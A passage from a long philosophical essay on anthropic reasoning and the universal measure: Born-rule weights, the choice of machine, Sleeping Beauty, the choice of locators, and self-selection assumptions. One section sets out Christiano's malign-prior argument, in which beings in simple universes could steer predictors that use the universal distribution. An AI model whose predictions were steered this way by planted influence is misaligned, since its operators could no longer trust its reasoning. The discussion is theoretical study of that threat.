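The tracking weights depend on the computer's history. A computer one atom thick has weight v if someone scraped off its other layer, but v/2 if the other layer came away as a working computer, even one that stopped a second later. The removed layer must therefore run for some minimum time before its removal counts as a split. The commenter says the weight divides only if both halves resemble the original enough for the program to keep tracking them. That resemblance is a matter of degree, and the question of how much is enough is close to the question of when the wire computer becomes two minds.

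Tracking also doesn't remove the effect of a computer's original thickness. If the early address still picks out a layer of atoms (and it may be wrong to measure locators in atoms at all), a computer built two atoms thick has twice as many starting addresses as one built a single atom thick, even after it loses a layer. The reply also depends on tracking programs being short. A tracking locator contains an address plus instructions for following the computer, so it may well be longer than a fixed address. If it is 20 bits longer, the fixed address has about a million times its weight, and Dai's problem returns.

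### Branches with unequal weights

In the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, observers split all the time. Every result of a measurement occurs, each in a separate branch with its own copy of the observer, so it isn't obvious why the observer should expect one result more than another. Physicists describe a system by a wave function, which gives each possible configuration a number called an amplitude. Under the Born rule, the probability of a measurement result is the squared size of its amplitude.

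Suppose a measurement has two possible results, with amplitudes 0.6 and 0.8. The Born rule gives them probabilities of 0.36 and 0.64. Counting the branches equally gives 1/2 each, and weighting them by unsquared amplitude gives about 0.43 and 0.57.

To reproduce the Born rule, the locators for a branch with amplitude a would need a total weight proportional to a². If each branch had a single locator, the measurement would have to lengthen it by −log₂(a²) bits, which is about 1.47 bits for the first branch and 0.64 for the second. A program's length is a whole number of bits, so the right proportions would have to come from adding the weights of many locators of different lengths. A commenter on *Anthropics in a Tegmark Multiverse* suggested that a split adds one bit to an observer's description. That would make both results equally likely, which is correct only if their amplitudes are equal.

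Christiano hoped that the number of ways to specify an observer-moment would depend on the squared size of the part of the wave function that contains it. He thought this was a geometrical claim that should be easy to check. If his measure couldn't account for the Born rule, he would tentatively reject the mathematical multiverse he was defending. He promised to report the result.

In his second post he gave an argument that didn't need the calculation. Suppose the locator includes a procedure that uses random bits to draw one configuration from the wave function. Procedure A draws configurations in proportion to their squared amplitudes, and procedure B in proportion to the amplitudes themselves. A program then specifies a moment by supplying random bits that lead to it. In the example, 64 per cent of the strings of random bits lead to the second result under A, so that result's branch gets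 the right share of the weight.

Observation can then decide between the procedures, because what we see is typical under A and very improbable under B. If the results in the example follow the Born rule, each measurement favours A by about 0.014 bits on average. After 10,000 measurements the evidence is about 141 bits, so A would be favoured even if its program were 100 bits longer. A procedure that switched from one rule to the other just before an experiment would need extra bits to describe the switch, as would a theory in which the laws of physics change tomorrow.

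As one commenter objected, this puts the Born rule into the program and relies on experience to justify it, rather than deriving it. Christiano largely agrees, since he says that our being described by A is no more or less mysterious than the laws of physics being what they are. Dai had suggested that B might not pick out self-aware beings, which Christiano found plausible at first but unsatisfying.

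Christiano does give a reason to expect A to be simpler. The squared amplitudes always add up to one as the wave function changes, whereas B needs a correction to make its probabilities do so. Suppose the branch with amplitude 0.8 divides into two equal branches. Each has an amplitude of about 0.566, and their squares still add up to 0.64. Under B, the pair's combined probability rises from 0.57 to about 0.65, so an experimenter could make a result more likely by planning a further measurement to follow it. Under A, dividing a branch leaves its total probability unchanged, which is what Christiano wanted for dividing a computer.

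In *An Algorithmic Interpretation of Quantum Probability*, Randall (2014) uses Gleason's theorem to try to get closer to a derivation. Roughly, the theorem says that probabilities must follow the Born rule if they always add up to one and the probability of a result never depends on which other results the measurement could have had. Randall argues that program length guarantees the second condition, which physicists call noncontextuality. In his theory, the weight of a future mental state depends on the length of its shortest description, which is the same whichever measurement was intended.

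To connect these lengths with amplitudes, he assumes that the best way to compress a conscious state is a kind of Fourier transform, which rewrites data as a sum of waves. He thinks justifying this assumption for real human minds is too large a problem for now. He describes his argument as an informal defence of noncontextuality rather than a new formal proof of the Born rule.

The defence also needs the total weight to be the same for every set of alternatives. Randall divides weights by this total to get probabilities, so if it varies, the probability of a result depends on the alternatives after all, and Gleason's theorem doesn't apply. He appeals to the nature of probability to justify a fixed total, but a theory based on program lengths would need to show that the lengths themselves keep it fixed.

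His theory is also not quite UDASSA. He thinks supporters of his theory will almost certainly answer 1/2 in Sleeping Beauty, whereas UDASSA with equal locators gives 1/3. He believes Sleeping Beauty and the Born rule problem have the same structure, and he advises people to agree on an answer to the first before they argue about the second. He expects those who answer 1/3 to count branches or observers, and those who answer 1/2 to look for something in the underlying process, such as amplitudes.

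### Ten heads in a row

One critic thought the universal measure unlikely to be right, because we don't see simple sequences, such as ten heads in a row, more often than chance predicts. Christiano replied that the simplicity of ten heads raises their probability only slightly, if at all, above 1/1,024.

A rough calculation shows how large the excess would be. Programs that supply the ten results one by one give ten heads a probability of 2⁻¹⁰. A few others describe the same lawful world with an exception that makes these ten tosses land heads. If the exception takes s bits to describe,

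P(ten heads) ≈ 2⁻¹⁰ + 2^(−s).

With s = 12, ten heads is 25 per cent more likely than it should be. With s = 30, the excess is about one part in a million.

For someone who has never seen a coin tossed, "always heads" may be one of the shortest hypotheses available, so s could be small. After a million tosses that looked random, a program with an exception typically needs about 20 bits to encode where the exception begins, plus the bits that describe the new rule. Christiano compares a sudden change to "always heads" with an arbitrary change in the laws of physics. Another commenter added that a program for your experiences so far must already contain some way of producing random-looking tosses, so a run of heads needn't make it shorter.

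Ordinary Solomonoff induction has the same bias towards simple sequences, and loses it in the same way as evidence of randomness accumulates. Even people who never think about program length should expect ten heads slightly too often, because real coins are imperfect. A commenter on *Anthropics in a Tegmark Multiverse* calculated that a small bias towards heads raises the probability of ten heads five times as fast as that of a particular jumble with six heads. If a coin lands on one side 51 per cent of the time and you don't know which side, the probability of ten heads is

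(0.51¹⁰ + 0.49¹⁰) / 2 ≈ 0.000994,

or about 1.8 per cent more than 1/1,024. This could easily hide an excess of one part in a million.

The critic replied that Solomonoff induction is about the universe, whereas Christiano's measure is about experience. If every sequence occurs in some branch, a theory of the universe gives no reason to favour the observers who see simple ones. But Solomonoff designed his method to predict observations, so any program it uses to describe a whole world must also specify whose observations to print.

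The reply does point out that simple sequences can also gain weight when the coin is fair, because a run of heads can serve as a landmark. Christiano accepts that landmarks can increase an observer's weight if they are very easy to specify. Ten heads would help little, because so many people see them that the locator would still need extra bits to single out one person. Two hundred heads might work. If "someone who has just seen 200 heads" adds 50 bits to a program that searches for observers, the moment has a relative weight of about 2⁻⁵⁰ instead of 2⁻²⁰⁰. That is still only about one chance in a quadrillion, so nobody should expect to notice the effect. Anyone who did see 200 heads would have to predict the next toss without knowing whether the coin is rigged, in which case it will probably land heads again, or the run was only a landmark, in which case heads and tails are equally likely.

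## Can anyone work out what the universal measure implies?

Each result so far about the universal measure rests on a guess about which programs are short. Beauty's answer of 1/3 depends on locators having equal length, Christiano's conclusion about thick computers depends on locators picking out layers of atoms, and the low weight of Boltzmann brains depends on the assumption that no short program can locate one. Nobody has written any of these programs. The definition fixes every weight exactly once someone chooses a universal computer, but it doesn't provide a way to find out what the weights are.

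### A hundred bits either way

The shortest program for a string depends on the machine that runs it. The invariance theorem limits how much. For any two universal machines U and V there is a constant c such that, for every string x,

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c,

where K_U(x) is the length of the shortest program that prints x on U, and K_V(x) the same for V. Since U is universal, some program makes it imitate V. Put that program in front of anything written for V, and U prints the same output. So U never needs more bits than V plus the length of the imitation program. The same goes for V imitating U, and c is the length of the longer imitation program.

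If x is a billion bits long and c is 100, the theorem is reassuring. It is less so for comparing two moments, because the odds depend on the difference between two lengths, and 2¹⁰⁰ is about 1.3 × 10³⁰. Take Sleeping Beauty, with Rice's hidden number in her brain to make the three wakings three different strings. On machine U their programs are equally long, and heads gets 1/3. Another machine could leave the program for H1 alone and add 100 bits to the programs for T1 and T2 without breaking the theorem. Then

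P(heads) = 1 / (1 + 2 × 2⁻¹⁰⁰) ≈ 1 − 1.6 × 10⁻³⁰.

A machine that shortened the tails programs by 100 bits instead would give heads a probability of about 4 × 10⁻³¹. The trillion-to-one preference that made the Presumptuous Philosopher notorious corresponds to only about 40 bits.

Defenders usually reply that the choice of machine stops mattering as evidence comes in. Neth (2022) sets out the argument in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*. Universal distributions built on different machines stay within a constant factor of one another, so once normalised they agree about which events have probability zero. A standard theorem of Bayesian statistics then implies that, with probability one, the largest gap between their predictions about anything shrinks to zero as observations accumulate. People also have enough observations to make a handicap of 100 bits look small, since thirty years of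 experience comes to about 7.6 × 10¹⁶ bits at ten megabytes a second, a rate Carlsmith uses for illustration.

But evidence E changes the odds between two hypotheses only if one of them makes E more probable:

P(H1 | E) / P(T1 | E) = [P(H1) / P(T1)] × [P(E | H1) / P(E | T1)].

Duplicates share all their data, so the last factor is 1 and the odds remain those set by the machine, however long Beauty stays awake in the room. The theorem still holds, since users of the two machines will agree once the experimenters tell her what day it is, but by then she already knows the answer to the question the weights were supposed to address.

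Convergence can also come too late in ordinary prediction. Neth imagines someone who has seen ten zeros in a row. On a natural machine, the program for endless zeros is shorter than the program for ten zeros followed by endless ones. On a machine with different built-in operations, the second program is shorter, so someone using that machine expects a one next. Neth calls such machines "gruesome", after the philosopher Nelson Goodman's invented colour "grue", which describes things already observed if they are green and all other things if they are blue.

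Allowing only natural machines is circular if "natural" means simple and simplicity means having a short program, because a program's length depends on the machine. Carlsmith thinks that people who propose this restriction are relying on simplicity as an objective feature of things, when the theory was supposed to define it. Dai had given up looking for the right machine by 2007. In messages he later reposted as *“UDT2” and “against UD+ASSA”*, he wrote that some machine would have to be uniquely suitable, and that nobody knew what a justification for choosing it would look like.

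One person suggested to Carlsmith that we pick a machine on which the physics we have discovered has a short description. Carlsmith objects that a prior is supposed to capture what we expect before we discover any physics. Anyone free to choose the machine to suit a conclusion could also make "my desk is about to turn into an elephant" the most probable prediction.

### Approximations that needn't agree

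No program can calculate the weights exactly, even for a fixed machine. The usual reply is that one can approximate them, and Rathmanner and Hutter treat Solomonoff's method as a gold standard for practical methods to approach.

Neth argues that this reply undermines the one about convergence. An approximation that people can use must be a computable probability distribution, and the philosopher Hilary Putnam showed in 1963 that every such distribution fails to predict some computable sequence. Given a distribution p, we can build such a sequence one bit at a time. The next bit is 1 if p gives 1 a probability below 1/2 after the bits so far, and 0 otherwise. A program can do this because p is computable, yet p never gives the actual next bit a probability above 1/2. The probability p gives the whole infinite sequence is therefore zero.

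Different approximations can have different blind spots. Putnam's recipe produces endless zeros when applied to a distribution that treats every bit as a fair coin toss. That distribution gives the sequence probability zero, but another computable distribution might give it probability one. When two distributions differ in which events have probability zero, the convergence theorem no longer applies, and at least one of them must give positive probability to the two moving towards complete disagreement as they are updated on the same evidence.

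So, Neth says, if the defender uses a computable approximation, she can't count on evidence to eventually remove the effect of her choice of machine or approximation. If she insists on convergence, she is left with a distribution that nobody can use. She could require all approximations to rule out the same patterns, but these would include computable ones, which a universal method was supposed not to rule out in advance. Or she could say that her real credences are the uncomputable ones and that approximations merely help her report them, but Neth doubts that a brain or a computer can have uncomputable credences.

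The argument shows that sensible approximations aren't guaranteed to converge, not that they will diverge. Losing convergence also matters little in Beauty's case, where it didn't help anyway. A worse problem for observer-moments is that anyone who approximated the weights by running programs would have to stop long before one had simulated a universe from its beginning to the present. They would never reach the world-plus-locator programs, and would attribute a moment's whole weight to programs that write the moment out bit by bit.

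Supporters estimate program lengths by thinking about what a program would have to contain, not by running programs. But describing a program gives only an upper limit on the length of the shortest one. Suppose the shortest known programs for moments x and y have 1,000 and 1,010 bits. The odds seem to be about 1,000 to 1 in favour of x. If somebody then finds a 990-bit program for y, the estimate changes to about 1,000 to 1 in favour of y. Nobody can rule out further reversals like this, because there is no general method for telling which programs will halt.

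### Does the shortest program build a world?

People who talk about locators assume that the shortest programs for a human observer-moment first simulate a world and then extract the moment from it. Carlsmith distinguishes this from the further assumption that the program's text divides the same way, with one stretch of bits for the world and another for the locator.

The main argument for the first assumption is that a moment contains a great many bits. The Mandelbrot set is an infinitely detailed shape generated by a one-line formula, and giving the formula and the coordinates of a small region takes far less space than describing what the region looks like. A brain might be like that region. Carlsmith finds this plausible but points out that the argument compares only two of the many possible ways to compress a brain state.

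Another argument is that we are observers in an external world and Solomonoff's method converges on the truth, so it must converge on programs that contain such a world. Carlsmith suspects that this begs the question, since anyone who doubts whether short programs build worlds should also doubt whether the method leads to the truth about them. The method converges on good predictions, and a program can predict our observations without describing our world correctly. In the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a few simple rules, a large enough pattern can carry out any computation. One of the shortest programs for your experience might run that game for an immense time until some pattern in it simulates our physics. That program would still contain a world and a locator, but the world would be the grid, so the size and age of our universe would be little help in estimating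 the locator's length.

The second assumption looks more doubtful, because using the same bits twice can make a program shorter. Carlsmith imagines a locator that treats the description of the world as a set of coordinates. In the earlier estimate, picking out a place and a moment in the observable universe took 340 bits. If "go to the address spelled by the first 340 bits of this program" takes only 20 bits, an observer at that address has 2³²⁰ times the weight of their neighbours. But there are at most about a million 20-bit instructions, and the observable universe is so empty that a million arbitrary addresses would almost certainly contain no observers.

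The chain rule of algorithmic information theory also offers some support here. Under this rule, the length of the shortest program for a pair of objects equals, up to a constant, the length of the shortest program for the first object plus the length of the shortest program that computes the second object from that first program. So there is always a nearly shortest program that describes the world and then the place, provided the second part can use the first. But the constant depends on the machine, and a constant of 100 bits was already enough to produce either answer to Sleeping Beauty.

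### Which locator?

Suppose that both assumptions hold. The measure's answers still depend on what kind of locator is shortest, and addresses are only one kind. Carlsmith considers the instruction "pick an observer-moment at random", followed by the random bits that make the choice. Suppose the instruction takes s bits and Beauty is the only person in either world. On heads there is one waking, and choosing it takes no further bits. On tails one more bit chooses between the two. With world programs of w bits, the weights are

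heads: 2^−(w + s)

tails: 2 × 2^−(w + s + 1) = 2^−(w + s).

So heads gets 1/2, where equal locators gave 1/3. (If the instruction ranges over every waking of every human, the answer goes back to nearly 1/3, just as it did when Beauty widened her reference class under SSSA.)

The universal measure adds up programs of both kinds. Let a be the weight that addresses give each waking, and b the weight that the random choice gives each world as a whole. Then

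P(heads) = (a + b) / (3a + 2b).

If the random choice takes ten fewer bits to specify than an address, so that b = 1,024a, this is 0.4998. If it takes ten more, this is 0.3334. Which side is right in the field's best-known dispute would then depend on a few characters of code.

Neal's generous estimate is that the real observable universe has held 10⁴² observers. If each lives for about thirty years, their lives contain roughly 10⁵² tenths of a second, and picking out one takes 173 bits, 167 fewer than the 340-bit address. A random choice among observers therefore takes fewer bits than the address only if the machine can recognise an observer with fewer than about 167 extra bits, roughly the space of 21 typed characters. Nobody has a definition of "observer" anywhere near that short, which favours addresses. But a cruder filter, such as "near the surface of a planet", might save more bits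 than it takes to specify. The shortest locator is probably some mixture of filters and coordinates, and nobody can check all the candidates.

Carlsmith makes the same point with a deliberately silly example. God tosses a fair coin. On heads, he creates ten identical people in a row of ten rooms. The doors are numbered with the first ten primes from left to right, and the people's hats get larger from right to left. A pigeon sits on every second hat, singing a Britney Spears song, each song less popular than the last. The third pigeon from the right will one day invent artificial general intelligence. On tails, there are 90 rooms arranged in a similar way, and the pigeons' neurons are twice as thick and made of gold.

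SIA gives heads a probability of 1/10 and SSA gives it 1/2, and neither calculation requires examining the pigeons. The universal measure's answer depends entirely on the locator. The table applies the earlier code for numbered rooms, first to the door numbers and then to the hats, counted from the smallest. It assumes that the 90 rooms on tails are numbered with the first 90 primes.

| Locator | Chance of leftmost room, given heads | Chance of rightmost room, given heads | Credence in heads |
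|---|---|---|---|
| Addresses of equal length | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Random choice of person | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Door number | 0.37 | 0.006 | 0.49 |
| Hat, smallest first | 0.009 | 0.56 | 0.48 |

Locating people by door number favours the person on the left by 64 to 1, while locating them by hat favours the person on the right by the same margin. A locator that started from the inventive pigeon would favour whoever was sitting beneath it. Real people also differ in many ways at once, and any of those differences might take the fewest bits to specify.

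### Why aren't you a quark?

It is odd for a locator to search for observers at all. The world part of the program already contains the laws of physics, so an instruction written in terms of particles should add very few bits. An instruction written in terms of observers has to define "observer" in code, and philosophers have failed to define it even in ordinary language. Carlsmith says you would initially expect the shortest locators to print a few bits from the history of some low-numbered quark.

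Finney's restriction to objects of roughly our own complexity partly addresses this. Other rules explain it no better, since SSA and SIA start from the fact that you are an observer.

Carlsmith accepts this but isn't fully satisfied, because supporters of the universal measure often offer it as a theory of everything. Someone already committed to the theory can learn from her own existence that locators for observers must be shorter than they look, but someone still deciding whether to believe it should notice that it seemed to predict a quark rather than an observer. That bad prediction counts against the measure as an explanation of why there is a "you" with experiences at all, but not as a rule for dividing credence among people who might be you.

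### Worlds that no program can compute

Besides objecting to the choice of machine, Dai complained that computation covers only a small part of mathematics. Logicians study oracle machines, for instance, which can answer questions that no program can, such as whether an arbitrary program will ever halt. If a world could contain an oracle machine, a measure over all possible worlds should give that world some weight, but the universal distribution covers only worlds that a program can generate. Dai worried that no evidence could ever persuade an AI built with this measure that anything uncomputable exists.

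He tried replacing program length with the length of a description in set theory, the usual foundation for mathematics. That includes far more worlds, but it leaves open which version of set theory to use, and it still excludes a device that could decide the truth of every statement about sets.

The universal measure gives people in an uncomputable world some weight, because a moment is a finite string and for any finite string there is a program that prints it, if only by containing it word for word. No program computes their world, so their weight comes from programs that spell out their experience directly or that place it in a computable world where it also happens to occur. They would therefore be wrong about where they live, however carefully they applied the measure.

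Some supporters are willing to ignore uncomputable worlds, on the grounds that nobody could predict anything in them. Carlsmith doesn't accept this, since the universal distribution is itself uncomputable and its supporters say plenty about it. He prefers to use the measure only for the share of one's credence that goes to computable worlds. But then the measure doesn't determine how large that share should be, or how to compare a person in a computable world with her duplicate in an uncomputable one.

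### Beings who want to be found

Christiano argued in 2016 that other minds might be able to tamper with the universal distribution, and *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) restates the argument. Some very short programs describe lawful worlds, and if those worlds run for long enough, intelligent beings may evolve in them. The beings study their physics, find that it is simple, and realise that their world therefore contributes a good deal to the universal distribution. Their actions then affect the predictions of anyone elsewhere who uses that distribution. If they want to influence other universes, they have a reason to choose their actions with those predictions in mind. In a scenario from a comment on *response to what does the universal prior actually look like*, physicists in our own far future make this discovery when they find that a Turing machine with 22 internal states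 produces all of our physics. The rule table for such a machine takes fewer than 300 bits.

The beings would write a message in an easily specified part of their world. It would begin with the data that a predictor elsewhere has already received, so that the program "run this world and read that spot" fits those data, and then continue however the beings liked. In the case of observer-moments, they could simulate people like us and store the results somewhere easy to specify. You would then have to consider whether most of your weight comes from those stored results.

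Let our own world take w bits and your locator in it ℓ. Let the beings' world take v bits, the prominent spot c bits, and the choice of your moment from everything they store there r bits. The odds that you are in the archive are

2^[(w + ℓ) − (v + c + r)] to 1.

Suppose w is 1,000, ℓ is 340, v is 290 and c is 50. If r is 900, specifying you through the archive takes 100 fewer bits, and if r is 1,100 it takes 100 more. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate the dispute. The beings control c and can make it as small as their physics allows, whereas nobody designed our world to make you easy to find. They can also concentrate on moments that matter to them, such as when people are about to use the universal distribution to make an important decision. Even if the probability that they carry out the project is only 1 per cent, that adds less than seven bits.

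Critics reply that r may be enormous. To store your moment, the beings would have to work out that a world like ours is worth simulating, then pick your moment from all the moments in such worlds. They may also gain too little from the scheme to bother. A sceptical post, *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument*, objects that the argument needs beings who understand the universal distribution well enough to steer it without having the computing power to use it outright, and it isn't clear that understanding it takes so much less computing power than using it. A commenter answered that such gaps are everywhere, since some algorithms are vastly more efficient than others for the same problem.

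Penalising slow programs would weaken the beings' position. If a program lost half its weight each time its running time doubled, a world that took 10¹⁰⁰ steps to produce the archive would lose 332 bits. Our world would lose weight too, but probably less, because the archive can't exist until a civilisation has evolved and then simulated us. But this penalty changes the measure, and the measure's supporters would need a reason for the change other than disliking the result.

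In *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, Wyeth (2025) came to take the threat more seriously. He points out that Solomonoff's method gives no extra weight to the hypothesis that it is running on a computer inside the world it predicts, although any real predictor would be. He regards this as a mistake in the universal distribution, one that the beings in Christiano's argument might exploit, though he has many reservations about whether their scheme would work. In *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument*, Matolcsi argues that the threat depends little on the universal distribution and that a more general argument could replace the original. If so, giving up the universal measure wouldn't remove the worry. But for anyone who keeps the measure, even a small chance that r is low makes it harder to say where a moment's weight comes from.

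### Put everything in the locator, or guess

Some people who like the universal distribution would drop the division between world and locator. They propose a single fixed program that runs every other program in turn, a few steps at a time. Its output contains everything computable, including yesterday, other countries, other quantum branches and a world much like Middle-earth. On this view, all of these are real in the same sense, and learning about the world just means learning where you are in the output.

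This makes the second of Carlsmith's assumptions unnecessary, because no world part is left to separate. But it doesn't make the lengths easier to estimate, because to find you in the output, a locator has to specify which program contains you and where you are in that program's world. The w bits for the world are therefore now part of the locator. One version weights a moment by how early it occurs in the output instead of how briefly a program can specify it, which would favour fast programs and so give a different measure.

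The proposal also shows how easy it is to extract the wrong thing. If someone says "I'm from", you would bet that the next word is "California" rather than "Nuuk". But a locator that searches the output for a piece of text gives more weight to "Nuuk" because it is shorter. The locator therefore has to find a person hearing the words, not just the words, which again means describing an observer.

The remaining option is to treat the universal measure as the right answer, admit that you don't know what it is, and use ordinary judgement to guess what weights it probably gives. In the row of ten rooms, some people must have far more weight than others, but you can't tell which ones, so you might as well treat all ten equally. This gets rid of most of the strange preferences for low door numbers. It doesn't help with the coin, because the probability of heads ranges from 0.10 to 0.50 across the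 locators in the table, and you can treat people equally within each world without knowing how to compare ten people with ninety. It also doesn't help with an infinite row of rooms, where equal treatment is impossible.

A defender can say that every ideal is like this, since nobody carries out full Bayesian updating either. But Carlsmith thinks that when he roughly works out how much a negative Covid test should reassure him, he is doing a small version of the ideal calculation, and it is useful for the same reasons. He doesn't think this is true of his guesses about the shortest locator. He is more inclined to trust ordinary arguments for 1/3 in Sleeping Beauty than any guess about program lengths, and he advises against basing important decisions on such guesses when the result would look bad by common-sense standards.

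## Does a measure over moments say what to expect next?

You can't work out what you will experience next from the weights of observer-moments alone, even if you know them all exactly, because a measure doesn't specify which moments follow which in a person's life. Mr. Amnesiac could calculate his 23/24 chance of staying in Room 1 only because he also knew the order of his moments. If a machine is about to copy you, even a complete list of who will exist, and when, may not be enough to work out what you will experience next.

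### One half or one third?

Dai raised this problem in a comment to Christiano. Suppose someone copies you at time 0 and then copies the copy at time 1. At time 2, three people remember having been you. How likely are you to end up as the original?

You can work through the copyings one at a time. The first gives you a chance of 1/2 of being the original and 1/2 of being the copy. The second divides the copy's half between two people:

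original: 1/2

copy: 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4

copy of the copy: 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4.

Or you can count the people at time 2. There are three, so if they have equal weight, each has a chance of 1/3.

Both methods have awkward results. If you count the people at the end, your chance of coming out of the first copying as the original depends on what happens afterwards. If the copy's descendants eventually number 999, you should have been 99.9 per cent sure of becoming the copy, even if nobody had yet decided to make the others. If you go step by step, your chance of being the original is 1/3 when a machine makes both copies at once, but 1/2 when it makes the second copy from the first a microsecond later.

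The absolute self-selection assumption (ASSA) doesn't determine which of these answers is right. If each person at each stage counts as one moment, there is one moment before the copying, two after time 0 and three at time 2. All six have equal weight, so each has 1/6 of the total. If you find yourself at time 2 without knowing which person you are, your credence that you are the original should be 1/3. But before the copying you know which moment you are in. You want to know which later moment will be yours, and the weights are compatible with either answer.

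Unequal weights don't help. If locators track people through each split, as one of Christiano's commenters proposed for computers, the three final moments have weights in the ratio 1/2 to 1/4 to 1/4. These match the step-by-step answer, but you would still need a principle that your expectations should follow the weights of later moments. On the strict position, as Dai described it, there is no such thing as remaining yourself or becoming your copy, and you make choices by looking at the distribution over moments. He considered this a problem because people's preferences are about what they will experience.

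### Absolute or relative?

Members of the everything-list disagreed about whether to add the missing links. Under the relative self-selection assumption (RSSA), you treat your next moment as drawn from those that could follow your present one. If μ is a measure and S(x) is the set of moments that could come directly after x, then

P(y next, given x now) = μ(y) / Σ μ(z), summed over every z in S(x).

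With equal weights, this gives Dai's original a chance of 1/2 if everyone is awake between the two copyings, because there are then two possible next moments after each copying. If everyone is unconscious until time 2, three moments could come next and the chance is 1/3. The relative assumption therefore gives a definite answer, but one that depends on whether anybody wakes up between the copyings.

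The strongest argument for the absolute assumption is that it needs no theory of personal identity. Finney treated time as just one kind of relation among the parts of an information object, so his measure didn't need a notion of what comes next. He admitted that this left him unable to say when you are a given object, or whether you are first one and then another. Yet he also advised people facing a high-measure future and a low-measure one to expect the high-measure one. This advice assumes we already know which futures are ours, since the human moment with the highest measure tomorrow may well belong to a stranger.

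Supporters of the relative assumption can point out that every prediction anyone tests starts from a present state. A physicist wants to know the chance of each result given that she has set up the experiment, and it doesn't matter to her how rare physicists are. One list member compared an absolute distribution over moments to an absolute frame of reference in space. He added that every moment in such a vast collection has an infinitesimal probability, so only conditional probabilities mean anything.

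Another member hoped to have both kinds of probability. He proposed that the chance of moment B following moment A depends on how the two are related and on B's absolute weight, while B's absolute weight depends on its chances of following every other moment. He thought that, with as many equations as unknowns, the two kinds might determine each other. He called this a pet theory and left the equations to a future theory of consciousness. The equations may have more than one solution. Suppose B's chance of following A is proportional to their similarity multiplied by B's weight, and B's weight is the total that flows into it from all moments. Then you can satisfy both equations by putting all the weight on any one moment and having it always follow itself.

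The dispute matters most for survival. If a device tosses a quantum coin 20 times and kills you the first time it lands tails, then in the many-worlds interpretation you survive in branches with about a millionth of the original weight. No moment of yours follows your death, so under the relative assumption you should expect to survive every toss. The same reasoning applies to illness and old age, as long as you survive in some branch, however improbable. Under the absolute assumption, your moments after the 20 tosses have about a millionth of the weight of those before, and nothing guarantees that you will survive.

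Defenders of the absolute assumption argue that if people always survived, most of their moments would come at enormous ages. In a life of a million years, only one moment in 10,000 falls in the first century, so finding yourself aged 40 would be a remarkable coincidence. Supporters of the relative assumption reply that everyone who reaches a million was once 40, so being 40 is no coincidence. The argument from age works only if you think of yourself as a random moment of your own life, which they deny.

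This answers the objection, but the relative assumption still leaves S(x) undefined. If no branch contains a survivor with all your memories, it is unclear whether your next moment could belong to someone with half of them, or with none. There are also vastly more ways for a brain to decay into a state without experience than into one with it. The relative assumption guarantees survival because it excludes states without experience by definition.

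### Müller's rule for the next state

Müller starts with the chances of what comes next and doesn't assume a list of moments in a world. In his theory, an observer's state is a finite string of 0s and 1s that records everything in her memory, conscious or not, and everything she is observing. Every string counts as the state of some conceivable observer, though hardly any resemble a human's. At each step, the observer gains one bit. If her state is x, the chance that the next bit is a is

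P(a | x) = P(xa) / P(x),

where xa is x with a added at the end. P is the version of the universal distribution that counts every program whose output begins with the string, rescaled so that the chances of 0 and 1 sum to one.

The toy machine with 22 programs shows how this works. Suppose the first three bits are 010. The machine prints 0101 with weight 5/64 and 0100 with weight 1/64, so the chance that the next bit is 1 is

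(5/64) / (5/64 + 1/64) = 5/6.

The pattern is likely to continue because more programs, and shorter ones, print the string that continues it. A universal machine behaves similarly over long stretches. After n ones in a row, the chance of a zero is roughly 1/n for most n.

Müller intends these numbers as chances, not as the observer's beliefs. An insect walking towards the edge of a table has a high chance of experiencing a fall, even if it is too simple to believe anything. The chances depend only on the insect's state, which may contain traces of the edge that the insect hasn't noticed.

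He would have preferred a theory in which the next state could be any string, including a shorter one. In the version he can define, strings only grow, so observers never forget anything. He treats this version as an approximation for cases where forgetting doesn't matter.

### How a world appears

The theory assumes no physical world, so Müller has to explain why observers seem to live in one. His main theorem concerns computable measures, which here are rules that a program can use to calculate the probability of each next bit. Let μ be such a rule and K(μ) the length of the shortest program for it. Then, with probability at least

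2^(−K(μ)),

the observer's chances P(b | x₁…xₙ) get ever closer to μ(b | x₁…xₙ) as the number of bits n grows.

The proof starts from dominance, which means that P gives every string at least 2^(−K(μ)) times the probability that μ gives it. Solomonoff's convergence result then implies that if μ generates the bits, the universal predictions approach μ's with probability one. The sequences on which this happens have total probability one under μ, so by dominance they have total probability at least 2^(−K(μ)) under P.

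Once the chances are close to μ, an observer can predict her future by modelling the computation that produces μ. This computation follows a short set of rules, starts in a simple state and uses random bits. Müller argues that she will regard it as an external world with simple, probabilistic laws. Her own state is the part of the computation that a locator reads off. Supporters of UDASSA assume that the shortest programs divide into a world and a locator, and here the same division is a useful description for the observer.

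The theorem gives a minimum probability for each rule, but that minimum is tiny for complex rules, so the theorem doesn't show that observers will very probably see a lawful world. If it takes 1,340 bits to specify a world and an observer's place in it, as in one of the earlier examples, the minimum is about 10⁻⁴⁰³. Müller doesn't know whether the chances converge to some computable rule with probability one, but he assumes that they do. He also suggests that an observer who lost most of her memory would get another chance to settle into a lawful world, but this suggestion relies on forgetting, which his working version can't describe.

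A simple world also needn't be interesting. A program that copies its random input straight to the output is very short, so an endless life of pure noise has one of the highest minimum probabilities. The theorem helps explain why the laws an observer finds would be simple, but not why there would be planets or other people.

### Other people and probabilistic zombies

Suppose Alice lives in such a world and meets Bob. Her world assigns a probability to each thing she might see happen to him. The probabilities for what Bob himself will experience come from the universal distribution, conditional on his state. Müller has to show that the two sets of probabilities agree, since otherwise Alice might be almost certain to see Bob watch the sunrise while Bob was almost certain to experience something else.

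He proves that the two sets of chances converge as Bob's state gets longer, with probability one according to Alice's world. The proof requires that Bob's record in her world grows forever and never loses anything. Alice and Bob share a world to the extent that real people meet these conditions.

If Bob's state is too simple, the chances can differ greatly, and Müller then calls the Bob that Alice sees a probabilistic zombie. He expects this when Bob's state takes far fewer bits to describe than the laws of Alice's world and Bob's location in it. Suppose the state takes 100 bits and the world and location take 1,340. A program that prints Bob's state and then continues in some other simple way outweighs Alice's world by roughly 2^1,240 to 1. Müller hasn't proved the general claim, but calls it a reasonable conjecture. The name is a little misleading, because philosophers' zombies have no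 experience, while every state in this theory has a first-person perspective. A probabilistic zombie's likely future is different from the one other people see.

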